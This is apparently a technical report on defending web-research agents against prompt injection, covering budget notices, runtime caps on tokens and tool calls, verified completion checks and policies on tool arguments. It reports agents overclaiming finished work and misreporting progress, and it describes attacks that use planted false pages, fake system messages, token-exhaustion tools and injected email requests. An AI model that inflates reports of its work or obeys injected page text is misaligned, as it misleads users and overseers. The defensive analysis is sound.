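The evidence that models reliably recognize false claims in web content is much weaker. In the judging study, warnings helped some models on some tasks but not others, and Golinelli and colleagues' agents wasted many turns on planted evidence. IH-Challenge doesn't train this skill, because its programs check whether an answer respects an instruction rather than whether the model accepted a false claim. A similar method might work if trainers asked questions whose answers they knew, put false pages among the search results, and used a program to mark the final answer.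 It would be harder to apply to open-ended research, where there is no known answer to check against.

### A separate channel for the remaining budget

An agent limited to ten fetches works better if it is given a count of how many remain. It should use its last fetch on the most promising source, then write its answer. The runtime keeps the count and can pass it to the model, but the model must be able to distinguish the runtime's notice from a fake one in a web page.

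If the runtime adds notices about the agent's fetch budget to the end of each fetched page, the genuine notice and the attacker's text arrive in the same message. The model then has to learn that statements about its budget in tool results are sometimes true, which an attacker can exploit. With a cap of ten fetches, a false notice that the cap has been raised does little harm if the runtime refuses the eleventh. It is more dangerous to tell the agent falsely that no fetches remain, because it may stop after, say, four pages, and a cap can't prevent an agent from stopping early.

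The runtime should therefore send the count in a system or developer message, which a web page can't write to. OpenAI's message format allows this because the application sets each message's role, and only system and developer messages can carry settings. OpenAI was building support for a setting that limits how many tokens the model may generate. The developer can add a standing instruction that genuine budget notices arrive only in these messages, so the model can dismiss any that appear in a web page without assessing them.

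Under Anthropic's rules, how much Claude trusts an instruction also depends on the channel it arrives through. If text in the user's message is presented as coming from the operator and nothing confirms it, Claude should normally give it only the trust due to a user. Claude can be less wary when such text asks for more caution, since it would usually agree to that for a user anyway. This is reasonable for a request not to swear. But an instruction to stop working also sounds cautious, and stopping can leave the user with a wrong or missing answer. The rule doesn't cover web pages, though a model could learn to apply it to them as well.

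A web page can still contain a convincing imitation of a message from a separate channel, and Ye and colleagues' findings suggest that a model may sometimes give more weight to a message's style than to its label. Guo and colleagues included fake system messages among the attacks they held back from training, and GPT-5 Mini-R resisted them significantly better than the original model. A developer can test a finished agent's resistance by planting a false budget notice in a test page and comparing the number of fetches with the runtime's own count.

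## Enforcing step, time and token limits outside the model

The runtime that reports to the bridge agent how many fetches remain can also block further fetches once none are left. It can also limit turns, time, tokens and spending. But developers have to enable most of these limits themselves, and an agent that stays within one limit can still use far too much of another resource.

### How the runtime counts

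The runtime can count because every model call and tool call passes through it. In outline, it works like this:

1. Before each model call, the runtime checks how many turns the run has taken and how long it has lasted. (A turn here is one pass through the loop.)
2. When the response arrives, the runtime adds the number of tokens that the model's provider reports, and can convert it to a price.
3. For each tool call in the response, the runtime adds one to that tool's count and refuses the call if the count is over the limit. Otherwise it starts a timer, and abandons the call if it takes too long.
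4. If the run as a whole has reached a limit, the runtime stops calling the model and returns an error or whatever result it has.

A limit on a single tool doesn't end the run. If the bridge agent attempts an eleventh fetch, it gets an error instead of a page and can still write an answer from the ten pages it has read. But if it reaches the whole run's limit on turns, tokens or time, the model can't write anything more.

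### Settings and defaults

Anthropic's Agent SDK doesn't limit turns or spending unless the developer sets a limit, though Anthropic calls a budget "a good default for production agents". OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a cap on turns in the company's SDK. The default in version 0.6.0 was 10 turns, according to a copy of the reference hosted by Tessl, a software company. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes the equivalent limit in LangGraph.

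| Setting | What it counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Agent SDK, `max_turns` | Turns | No limit | The run ends with an error and no final answer |
| Anthropic Agent SDK, `max_budget_usd` | Spending | No limit | The run ends with an error |
| Anthropic web search and fetch, `max_uses` | Calls to that tool before the final answer | No limit | The model gets an error and continues |
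| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | Turns | 10 (version 0.6.0) | The run ends with an error or a message the developer prepared |
| OpenAI API, `max_tool_calls` | Calls to all of OpenAI's built-in tools in one response | No limit | The API ignores further calls |
| LangGraph, `recursion_limit` | Steps of the program graph | Limited, adjustable for each run | The run ends with an error |

A cap on turns doesn't limit the number of fetches, because a model can request several pages in one turn. The cap also has to include a turn for the answer. An agent that makes ten fetches one at a time needs eleven turns, so a cap of ten would stop it after it had read every page but before it could answer.

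OpenAI's cap on tool calls applies to all its built-in tools combined, according to the API reference page *Cancel a response*, so one tool can use up the whole allowance. Functions that the developer supplies fall outside the cap and need a counter in the developer's own program. In a forum post, *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a developer reports setting the cap to five and often seeing more than 100 completed searches from OpenAI's deep research models. Those models are old and a single post is weak evidence of a general fault, but comparing the cap with the calls in the log takes little effort.

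Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that a developer's instructions can encourage Claude to search more or less readily, but that the developer must set `max_uses` to enforce a limit. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic also runs the agent loop, web search is on by default and has no such cap. Where the cap is available, it can still miss some searches. In newer versions of the tool, Claude by default searches from inside a short program that it writes to filter the results. If a long task spans several requests to Anthropic's servers, searches made this way in earlier requests don't count towards the cap.

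Long tasks stretch over several requests because the servers pause after a certain number of steps and wait for the developer's program to send another request. A program that always sends one puts no limit on the task, so Anthropic's *Server tools* advises developers to cap the number of continuations too.

### What the user receives

When an agent built with Anthropic's kit reaches its limit, the developer's program gets an error instead of an answer to show the user. The error includes the cost so far, the number of turns and an ID for resuming the run. OpenAI's kit raises an exception, which stops the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. That code can give the user a prepared message, for example that the agent ran out of turns and needs a narrower question.

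An agent can lose completed work when a limit ends its run. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* describes a developer who couldn't retrieve even the last tool result after the cap ended a run, and who got the same error on trying again. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the LangGraph user nirgi similarly reports that the program that started the agent doesn't get the partial response once the error occurs. A runtime that saves each result as it arrives avoids this.

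A carelessly written program can also treat a run that hit a limit as a success. When Claude exceeds its cap on searches, Anthropic's server returns a success status and puts the error inside the response. A paused task also arrives as an ordinary response, although Anthropic says a pause means the work isn't complete. If the program passes on the text as the answer, the user receives unfinished work as if it were complete, even without an attack. The runtime should therefore record why each run ended and tell the user.

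### Why the unit matters

Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation 25,000, and a research paper 125,000. A cap of ten fetches treats them all the same. The difference grows during the run, because the model reads each page again every time the runtime calls it. If an agent fetches $n$ pages one at a time and page $i$ has $r_i$ tokens, then by the time it answers, the model has read

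$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n+1-i)\, r_i$$

tokens of web content. For ten average pages, that is 137,500. If the first page is as long as a research paper and the other nine are average, it is 1,362,500, almost ten times as many, with the same ten fetches and eleven turns. If the long page comes last, the total is only 260,000. The bill would grow less steeply than these counts, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

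The simplest protection is to limit the length of each page, which Anthropic's fetch tool can do approximately. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens a page, the token count in the first example would fall from 1,362,500 to 212,500. But the tool may cut off the fact the agent needs.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026; not the SecAlign team) measured the effect on real agents. With the cap fixed at 100 steps, a single oversized tool result raised an agent's average use from 179,400 tokens to 912,800, about five times as many.

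Growth can also come from what the model writes. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an EMNLP paper, studied an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools, which is a stronger position than owning a web page. Across six models, the attack made agents write far more text while calling the tool, in many cases over 60,000 tokens per request. It multiplied the cost of a request by up to 658 and energy use by 100 to 560.

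The agents usually still completed the task, so users would have had no reason to complain. On one benchmark, the attack increased Llama-3.3-70B's output from 260 to 81,830 tokens per request, while its success rate fell from 98.1% to 96.2%. The server limited each response to 16,384 tokens, but that doesn't limit the total for a run, because the agent can write many responses.

The factor of 658 is so high largely because the starting point was tiny. It comes from Mistral Large, which went from 87 tokens to 57,255 on requests that normally need a single tool. If a research agent already uses 100,000 tokens, its usage would not grow by anything close to that factor. The absolute figures are a better guide, and they suggest that a developer should limit total tokens or spending as well as steps.

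A Claude Code run can exceed its spending cap because the program compares spending with the cap only after each response arrives, when the cost is known. If an agent with a $1 cap has spent 97 cents and the next response costs 40 cents, the run ends at $1.37, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. Anthropic tells developers to allow for this overrun.

### Reserving tokens before spending them

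Chen and colleagues avoid the overshoot by reserving tokens before each call. A trusted program called the Host manages the task, and a part of it called the Gateway handles every call to a model or tool. The Host divides the task into subtasks before the run starts. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't create new ones, so it can't get a larger budget by inventing more work.

Each subtask gets one grant of tokens, once the subtasks it depends on are complete. The agent can't get a second grant by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask. The size of the grant is

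$$B = \left\lceil (1+\epsilon)\,\max\{\hat{Y},\, q_1\} \right\rceil$$

where $\hat{Y}$ estimates how much a subtask needs when nobody is attacking, $q_1$ is the most that the first request could use, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin, set at 2% in the experiments. To get $\hat{Y}$, the researchers ran the agent on training tasks, took the 95th percentile of the largest subtask demands, and adjusted it for how far some tasks exceeded such estimates. If the grant wouldn't fit within the remaining budget, the Host suspends normal work rather than giving the agent a smaller one.

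Every model call then goes through four steps:

1. The Gateway reserves the most that the request could use, which is the length of the input plus the maximum length of the output.
2. It records the request and sends it.
3. It charges the tokens actually used and returns the rest of the reservation.
4. It checks the result and any side effects before the agent sees the result.

The Gateway keeps a ledger in which every token of the overall cap $H$ is in one of five places:

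$$H = S + P + A_{\text{subtask}} + A_{\text{ordinary}} + A_{\text{recovery}}$$

$S$ is the number of tokens the run has used, and $P$ is the number the Gateway has reserved for calls in progress. The last three terms count unused tokens: those granted to subtasks, those in the ordinary pool not yet granted, and those in a separate pool for recovering from interruptions. Because no call can use more than its reservation, $S$ can never exceed $H$.

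Suppose the cap is 200,000 tokens and the Host puts 10% in the recovery pool. It grants a subtask 60,000 tokens. The agent then makes a request for which the Gateway reserves 12,000, and the model uses 9,000:

| After this event | Spent | Reserved | Subtask | Ordinary pool | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| The Host makes the grant | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
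| The Gateway reserves tokens | 0 | 12,000 | 48,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| The model uses 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 51,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 |

Each row adds up to 200,000. Suppose the agent opens a page of 125,000 tokens. A separate limit on the size of tool results might stop it first. If not, the next model call would need to reserve more than 125,000 tokens, but the subtask has only 51,000, so the Gateway refuses the call before the model reads any of the page.

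The subtask then stops, and the Host may try to recover it. The Host also allows recovery after a temporary tool failure, or when the Gateway detects repeated calls that make no progress. To recover a subtask, the Host restarts the agent with a fresh context built from confirmed facts, leaving out the results that the Gateway has withheld. Actions that have already succeeded, such as a refund, aren't repeated.

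Recovery can draw only on the recovery pool, which is never refilled. Otherwise an attacker could keep provoking interruptions to get the agent more tokens. The experiments allowed three attempts per run, shared among all its subtasks.

A subtask counts as complete only when the Host has checked the application's own records, such as an order database, and issued a completion certificate. The agent or a tool saying the work is finished isn't enough. The Host then replaces the subtask's conversation with a short summary generated by fixed rules, so text planted in one subtask doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

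Reserving the maximum output can stop a subtask while it still has tokens left. This problem was more serious in the experiments than in the worked example, because the maximum output alone was 16,000 tokens for one model and 32,000 for the other. With a recovery pool of 20,000 tokens, the second model couldn't have made a single recovery call, so the actual caps must have been larger. The paper doesn't give them, so it is hard to tell how much waste the guarantee would have permitted in the worst case.

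### What the ledger achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. The baseline agent used the same model and the same division into subtasks, but without the grants, ledger, certificates or recovery.

Without an attack, the protected and unprotected agents performed about equally. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of tasks, and the protected agent used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83% to 86% with protection, and token use fell by 1.4%. Results varied more by task area. With Qwen, protection was accompanied by a fall in success on retail tasks from 69% to 64% and a 9.1% rise in token use on telecom tasks.

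The attacks caused three problems: oversized tool results, unwanted content that stayed in the context and accumulated, and repeated false errors. These were the results with Qwen when each attack was at its strongest:

| Attack | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, protected | Reduction | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized results | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower when protected |
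| Persistent context growth | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% baseline, 43% protected |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% baseline, 48% protected |

The protected agent used nearly the same number of tokens in all three cases, only 15% to 18% more than without an attack. The reductions differ so much mainly because the attacks added very different numbers of tokens to the baseline runs. Repeated errors added only about 39,000 tokens to a baseline run, so there was little to save.

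Part of the 22.5% token saving under persistent context growth came from tasks that the agent didn't finish. Dividing average token use by the success rate gives about 495,000 tokens per completed task for the protected agent and about 482,000 for the baseline. At that intensity, the system reduced token use per run but not per completed task. An operator might still want it because it makes the bill predictable, but users would notice the failures.

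The results with DeepSeek were similar. When the oversized results were largest, protection cut token use from about 720,000 to 186,000. It saved modest amounts under the other two attacks, and at their highest intensities the protected agent completed fewer tasks than the baseline.

The study doesn't show which part of the system produced the result, because the researchers removed only the recovery mechanism and tested the rest as a whole. The baseline let even the largest tool result into the context, so a simple length limit, like the one in Anthropic's fetch tool, might have achieved much of the 76.9%. Comparing the system with such a limit would have been more useful than comparing it with no protection at all.

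It's also unclear how the researchers calculated the grants. Under the paper's rule, a training task that the agent failed counts as infinitely demanding, and the method gives no estimate if the agent failed more than a few per cent of them. Yet the baseline with Qwen failed between 10% and 55% of ordinary test tasks in the four main areas. The researchers may have repeated training tasks until the agent succeeded, but they don't say so. The smallest area has three training tasks, which is too few for the rule to give an estimate, but the paper reports results there. The ledger works for a grant of any size, so this doesn't undermine it, but anyone copying the method would have to guess at an important step.

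### What the system has to trust

The guarantee that a run stays under its cap depends on several assumptions. The attacker can change anything a tool returns, including documents, database records and error messages, but can't tamper with the Host or the Gateway. The agent has no passwords or keys of its own, so it can't reach a model or tool by another route. The model's provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the maximum output. If a response uses more tokens than the Gateway reserved, the Gateway ends the run, but only after the run has used them.

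The Host also needs reliable records to check whether a subtask is complete. A company that runs a customer-service agent can check its own database to see whether a refund went through, but the bridge agent's developer has no database that shows whether the agent has read enough about a bridge.

The ledger and the grants need only token counts, so a research agent could use them without the certificates. The developer could treat the whole investigation as one subtask with one grant. That would limit the agent's token use but would not establish whether its answer was complete.

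### Tight caps and loose caps

A cap can help an attacker who wants the task to fail. If a normal run needs 50,000 tokens and the cap is 60,000, the attacker only has to waste 10,000 tokens to end it, which an average web page does if the model reads it four times. Raising the cap to 200,000 means the attacker has to waste 150,000 tokens, but it also lets an attacker who only wants to run up the bill make the run cost four times as much as it should, instead of 20% more.

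Chen and colleagues' recovery experiment shows how serious the first problem can be. When they switched recovery off, so that nothing followed the hard limit, the protected agent completed only 21% to 31% of tasks, averaged over all intensities of each attack, compared with 76% without an attack. With recovery on, it completed 55% to 64% and used less than 40% of the recovery pool.

Tight caps also cut off legitimate work. Anthropic says a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while comparative research can take ten or more. A single cap for both would either end the research early or let an attacker more than triple the searches on the simple question. According to LangChain's troubleshooting guide, complex agents may reach LangGraph's default limit during normal work.

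Setting a separate cap for each kind of task eases the conflict. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating a task's difficulty from the user's original instruction and giving the agent a matching quota of actions. Chen and colleagues base the estimate on past runs, which is harder for a new kind of question but doesn't require a model to guess. Neither estimate should depend on anything the agent reads during the run, because an attacker could then raise it.

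How generous the cap should be depends on the consequences of failure. Anthropic charges $10 for 1,000 searches, so 100 needless ones cost a dollar plus the tokens. Someone who needs the answer today would probably rather pay that than have the agent give up. For a company that runs the same agent a million times a month, a little waste in each run adds up, and an attacker who finds a way to cause that waste can do it repeatedly.

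A developer can reduce the harm from a tight cap by setting a second, lower limit. When the bridge agent reaches the lower limit, the runtime removes the search and fetch tools and gives the model one last turn to write down what it has found and what is missing. The attacker can still make the answer less thorough, but the user gets a partial answer, knows that it's incomplete, and can decide whether to pay for more.

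Automatic retries can also weaken a limit. If a program restarts a failed run three times with a fresh allowance each time, the real cap is four times the one the developer set. A count can also restart unnoticed without a retry. In Anthropic's kit, a message still waiting when the turn limit ends a run starts a new count of turns, but the spending total carries over from one message to the next, so a spending limit is safer for a long conversation.

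These caps do little to stop an agent from taking one harmful action. Shapira and colleagues, who attacked four browser agents, recommend limits on time and actions mainly to prevent endless loops, and note that such limits may not prevent "a single high-impact action". Likewise, tightening the turn cap in Rashidi's experiment did not make injected actions less frequent. Sending an unwanted email might use only a few hundred tokens, so the run would look like an ordinary low-usage run in the ledger.

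## Checking the evidence before a run may end as complete

A cap ends a run that goes on too long, but it can't be used to tell whether a run that ends by itself has done the work. Several teams built checks for that in 2026. The strictest is Liu's, in which the agent can only propose to stop.

An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it finished the work, even without an attacker. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files and describe how thorough their reviews were. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

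Some newer models make the opposite mistake. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked agents to report their progress during customer-service tasks. Leaving aside formatting errors, GPT-6 Astra's reports were always correct mid-task, but it reported finished tasks as complete only 48% of the time.

### Separating the proposal from the permission

The system Liu calls evidence-carrying termination uses three documents, only one of which the agent writes. The first is a list of requirements fixed before the run: what the answer must contain, how many pieces of evidence each part needs, which subject and dates the evidence must cover, and which calculations the agent may use. The second is a ledger of tool results. Each entry, called a receipt, identifies a tool call and records whether it succeeded, what value it returned, and what that value is about.

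The agent writes the third document, a certificate, when it wants to stop. For each part of the answer, the certificate gives a value, the receipts that support it, and the calculation that leads from one to the other. A fixed program with no language model in it then works through these checks:

1. The certificate must belong to this task and this ledger. The program compares digests, which are short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes.
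2. Every required part of the answer must be present, with no forbidden extras and no conflicting receipts.
3. Each receipt that the agent cites must exist, and the call behind it must have succeeded and passed validation.
4. The number of receipts must be right, and they must concern the right subject and dates.
5. The requirements must allow the calculation, with exactly the settings the agent used.
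6. The program repeats the calculation from the recorded values and must get the agent's answer, within a set tolerance.

If $R$ is the requirements, $E$ the ledger and $C$ the certificate, the decision is

$$V(C, E, R) = \begin{cases} \text{complete} & \text{if every check passes} \\ \text{continue} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the program returns "continue", it also gives the agent codes for the reasons, so the agent can look for the missing evidence. The program also returns "continue" if it hits an error. The permitted calculations come from a short list that includes copying a value, adding, comparing, sorting and combining sets. The agent can't add its own code to the list.

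### The check applied to the bridge question

Suppose the requirements for the bridge agent call for one opening year and three receipts from different sites, all about the right bridge. Combining sets is enough to test agreement, because if three pages give the same year, the combined set of years has one member. The agent proposes 1931:

| Evidence the agent cites | Decision |
|---|---|
| Three pages on different sites that give 1931 | Complete |
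| Two pages that give 1931 and one that gives 1932 | Continue |
| Two pages that give 1931 and one the agent never fetched | Continue |
| Three pages that give 1931, one of them about another bridge of the same name | Continue |
| Three pages that give 1931, all of them wrong | Complete |

The check stops the agent from claiming an agreement that the pages don't show, however the attacker's page has influenced it, but it doesn't address the last row.

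The system must also turn the prose on web pages into receipts, because the ledger requires a year and the identity of the bridge. Liu's simulated tools returned structured data, so the experiments avoided this problem. If a language model extracts the year, the attacker's text can influence what goes into the ledger. A simple program that looks for a year near the bridge's name is harder to manipulate, but it could easily pick up the year construction began by mistake.

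### The two experiments

For the first experiment, Liu generated 48 small data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates, and kept 36 for the final test. Each task had a finished version and eight versions with one fault each, such as a missing part, an altered value or evidence about the wrong subject. The right decision on all 288 faulty versions in that test was to continue the run.

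The fixed check accepted none of them, while the main comparison, a completion critic from existing agent software, accepted 252. But the critic was a weak baseline. On these tasks it approved answers through built-in shortcuts without calling a model, and a rule that trusted whatever the agent reported also accepted 252.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the whole record, is a fairer comparison. It accepted 56 of the 288 faulty versions and failed to accept 18 of the 36 finished ones. The model is now old, and a current one would probably do better.

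The score of zero is also less surprising because the faults closely match the checks. When Liu removed the check for missing parts, the program accepted all 36 answers with a part missing. Removing the repeated calculation let through all 36 altered values. The experiment shows that the program works as designed, but it provides little evidence about how the program handles errors that nobody anticipated.

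In the second experiment, the agents could keep working after a refusal. Each task began once from a finished state and once from an incomplete one, with three repeats. The main results cover 22 tasks, which gives 66 runs from each starting state. The controller in the table is the software that normally surrounds the critic and can attempt a recovery:

| What decides when to stop | Premature stops, of 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions, of all 132 runs | Average decision turns |
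|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 92 − 8 = 84 | 1.02 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Model that reads the whole record | 18 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Fixed check | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The critic reached 84 supported completions alone and 92 with its controller. The fixed check reached 97, but the difference of five from the controller could be due to chance. The difference in premature stops was 61 percentage points (95% interval 41 to 79), which is too large to attribute to chance.

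Both the fixed check and the controller accepted all 66 runs that were already complete at the start. Subtracting those leaves 31 supported completions from incomplete starts with the fixed check and 26 with the controller. The controller stopped the other 40 incomplete starts prematurely. With the fixed check, the other 35 ended without an accepted answer, many probably because Liu allowed only four decisions and three extra tool calls. The main gain from the fixed check was therefore that incomplete runs were no longer accepted as complete.

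Compared with the controller, the fixed check added an average of 0.90 decision turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.34 seconds and about a quarter of a cent per run. That would be about $2,460 for a million runs, which seems a small expense if wrong answers have any consequences. But the tasks were small and synthetic, and each extra turn would cost more for a research agent with a long context. The faults also did not include hostile web text.

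### A supported answer can still be false

Liu claims only that the recorded results support the answer, provided the requirements are adequate and the ledger has not been falsified. A digest can show that a stored page has changed, but not whether the page was wrong when the agent fetched it.

Models readily accept false pages. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports a test in which models answered from ten search results. They accepted a fabricated claim 88.1% of the time when one of the ten documents was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. Requiring three sites to agree should help against a single false page, because the agent's answer can't be accepted on that page alone.

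How much it helps to check a fact on several sites depends on whether the sites are independent. If three pages each had an independent 5% chance of giving the same wrong year, all three would give it about once in 8,000 cases. If two of them copied the year from the third, all three would give it once in 20 cases.

Even factually correct pages can mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the agent's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 17.3. Checking the subject and dates can catch this kind of error, but only if the requirements are precise enough to distinguish, say, the year a bridge opened from the year construction finished.

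A check can require evidence from outside the run's record. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, separate evidence in the record from evidence gathered by inspecting the delivered work afresh, and never pass a result on the record alone. On 89 command-line tasks with five attempts each, their system picked a successful attempt for 80 tasks, while a scoring method that used the same model did so for 74. A fresh inspection of software can mean running the program. For the bridge, it would mean consulting an archive or searching the web again, and a second search could return the same false page.

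### Other completion checks

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) also lets a run end as done only after a program has run every check and all of them have passed, but a language model writes the checks at the start. In a test with 1,050 runs per system, 0.95% of *Goal-Autopilot*'s runs ended in a false claim of success, compared with 8.10% and 25.05% for two systems without this rule.

Much of that improvement came from not attempting the work, because in 866 runs an audit rejected the plan before the agent did anything. The results table lists 85 real successes, compared with 293 for the system with the most false claims. The figure of 85 may be wrong, since it makes the row add up to 1,055 runs and the percentages in the text imply 80. In 750 runs on real software repairs, the system had no successes, and all five of its claims of success were false.

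The weak point is the model that writes the checks. In an earlier trial, a model turned a requirement to reject several kinds of dangerous file path into a single test, which the agent passed with one line of code. Liu avoids this problem by assuming good requirements, but a product that takes any question from any user would need something to write them. If a model writes them, it should do so before the agent reads any web page, so that an attacker can't influence them. Sun and colleagues have a model derive the requirements without seeing the agent's work, which also prevents the agent from quietly narrowing its own task.

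Checks written by people fail too. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe 47 faulty checks they found in their own published code. Some passed when what they were supposed to examine was missing. A rule that no cited page may contradict the answer has this flaw, because an agent can satisfy it by citing nothing. Other checks relied on a value supplied by the party being checked, as would happen if the bridge agent labelled its own sources "independent".

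After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but they wrongly accepted 23.3% of results with new kinds of damage. This is a good reason to be cautious about Liu's zero, which also comes from a known set of faults.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to inspect the saved files without seeing the agent's account of its work. On 108 desktop tasks, this model caught problems such as a calendar import that had saved only 8 of 14 events. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, and the errors it missed were mostly wrong values or faulty reasoning. A second model that reads the same source in the same way tends to repeat the agent's mistake, and on the web that source could be the attacker's page.

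Coding agents already offer simpler versions. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a Claude Code command that has a small, separate model judge after each turn whether the user's condition holds. That model runs no tools and sees only the conversation, which may include untrusted content. In OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the working model itself may mark a goal complete after comparing it with evidence such as test results. As checks on finishing, both are advisory because a model makes the decision.

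### Why the check needs a separate cap

If no three sites give the same opening year for the bridge, a program that can only return "complete" or "continue" will never let the agent finish. An attacker could exploit this by publishing pages with conflicting years. The check would prevent a false completion but make the run longer.

This also happens without attackers. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a customer-service task in which a fixed check blocked a forbidden action. The agent kept triggering the refusal instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five attempts.

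Adding a model as a second judge can make this worse, because an attacker who wants the agent to keep running can gain a great deal by using prompt injection to make the model keep refusing approval. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a run needs approval from both a fixed check and a model, the model can't cause any additional false completions. They conclude that prompt injection against the model gains an attacker nothing, which is right only if the attacker wants the agent to stop too soon.

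The runtime therefore has to be able to end the run without the check's approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code overrides a stopping check that has blocked eight times in a row without progress, and developers can raise that number. A user can also write a limit such as 20 turns into the condition for the goal command, but that limit is only advisory because the small model judges it from the conversation.

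Ending a run this way must not make it count as complete. *ADF-EA* (2026), which describes a system for supervising agents, has the rule "Stopping grants no completion authority." If the bridge agent reaches its cap with only two agreeing pages, the run is still incomplete. Liu also allows a run to end as "stuck", but leaves that decision to the surrounding software, because a failed check doesn't prove that the agent has no way forward.

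### Tasks without checkable requirements

Some tasks give a program nothing definite to check. OpenAI advises against using its goal feature for requests like "Make this better", because it's unclear when they are finished. The calculations Liu permits are arithmetic, sorting and selection, which can't establish that an argument is sound or a summary is fair. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) says its method checks that agents have covered the required work but doesn't certify the quality of an open-ended answer.

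Lists are an awkward case in between. If a user asks for every bridge a certain engineer designed, a program can check that a page supports each entry. It can't confirm that the list is complete without a reliable catalogue for comparison, and a user who could consult that catalogue would have little need for the agent.

A developer can still check parts of an open-ended answer. If the user asks why the engineer chose a suspension bridge, a program can confirm that the agent fetched every page it cites and that each quotation appears on the cited page. OpenAI suggests asking for a report that separates confirmed findings from approximate ones and from claims the agent couldn't test. This helps the user decide what to trust, though a person still has to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

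## Enforcing which tools may be used, on what and with whose approval

The bridge agent can stay within its caps and give a well-supported answer but still email the user's notes to a stranger. To prevent that, a developer has to limit the agent's tool calls. The developer can write rules about tools and their arguments, track which data came from web pages, give the pages to a separate reader, or restrict what the agent's programs can do on the computer. Some calls will still need approval from a person or another model.

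### Rules on tools and arguments

Suppose the bridge agent has to email its report to the user. The developer can't remove the email tool, but can restrict its arguments:

1. Before the run, the developer writes a rule for each tool. For email, the recipient must be the user's own address.
2. When the model requests an email, the runtime compares the recipient with the rule.
3. If they match, the runtime sends the email. If not, it returns a refusal to the model.

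The rule prevents emails to the attacker, but it restricts only the recipient, so the attacker's page can still influence what the email to the user says.

Such rules are hard to write when nobody knows the right argument for a tool call in advance. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent has to get the payee and the amount from the file. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and sorted the tasks by how much the user's request left open. A fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left even the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. The success rates for the two more specific kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%.

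One of the ten defences, Progent, derives its rules from the user's request and can update them during the run. It cut the success rate of attacks that adapted to the defended agent from 52.4% to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini, and lowered task success by at most seven percentage points. On many of the open-ended tasks, its rules allowed only read-only tools, which blocks the attacker but presumably also prevents the agent from doing some of what the user asked.

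A rule can stop an attack without recognising it. PIGuard, by contrast, is a filter that looks for text resembling an injection. It blocked every fixed attack on the same model, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

### Tracking where data came from

A developer can also let outside data into a run but keep it away from consequential calls. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the process roughly as follows:

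1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from a web page, a second model extracts it. This model can't call tools or send instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter stores the fact with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
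5. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

An instruction on the page reaches only the second model, and the most it can do is change the value that this model returns.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper from Microsoft, state the rules for labels precisely. Let $T$ mean trusted and $U$ untrusted, with $T \sqsubseteq U$. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

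$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

so anything derived even partly from untrusted data is itself untrusted. The runtime allows a call to a tool $f$ only if

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{for every argument } i$$

Here $\ell$ is the label of the context in which the model chose the call, $\ell_i$ is the label of the $i$-th argument, and $\pi_f$ and $\pi_i$ are the least trusted labels that the policy accepts. For the bridge agent's email, the policy could require a trusted context and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body. An address taken from the attacker's page has the label $U$, so the runtime refuses to send anything to it. The year 1931 also has the label $U$, but the policy allows it in the body.

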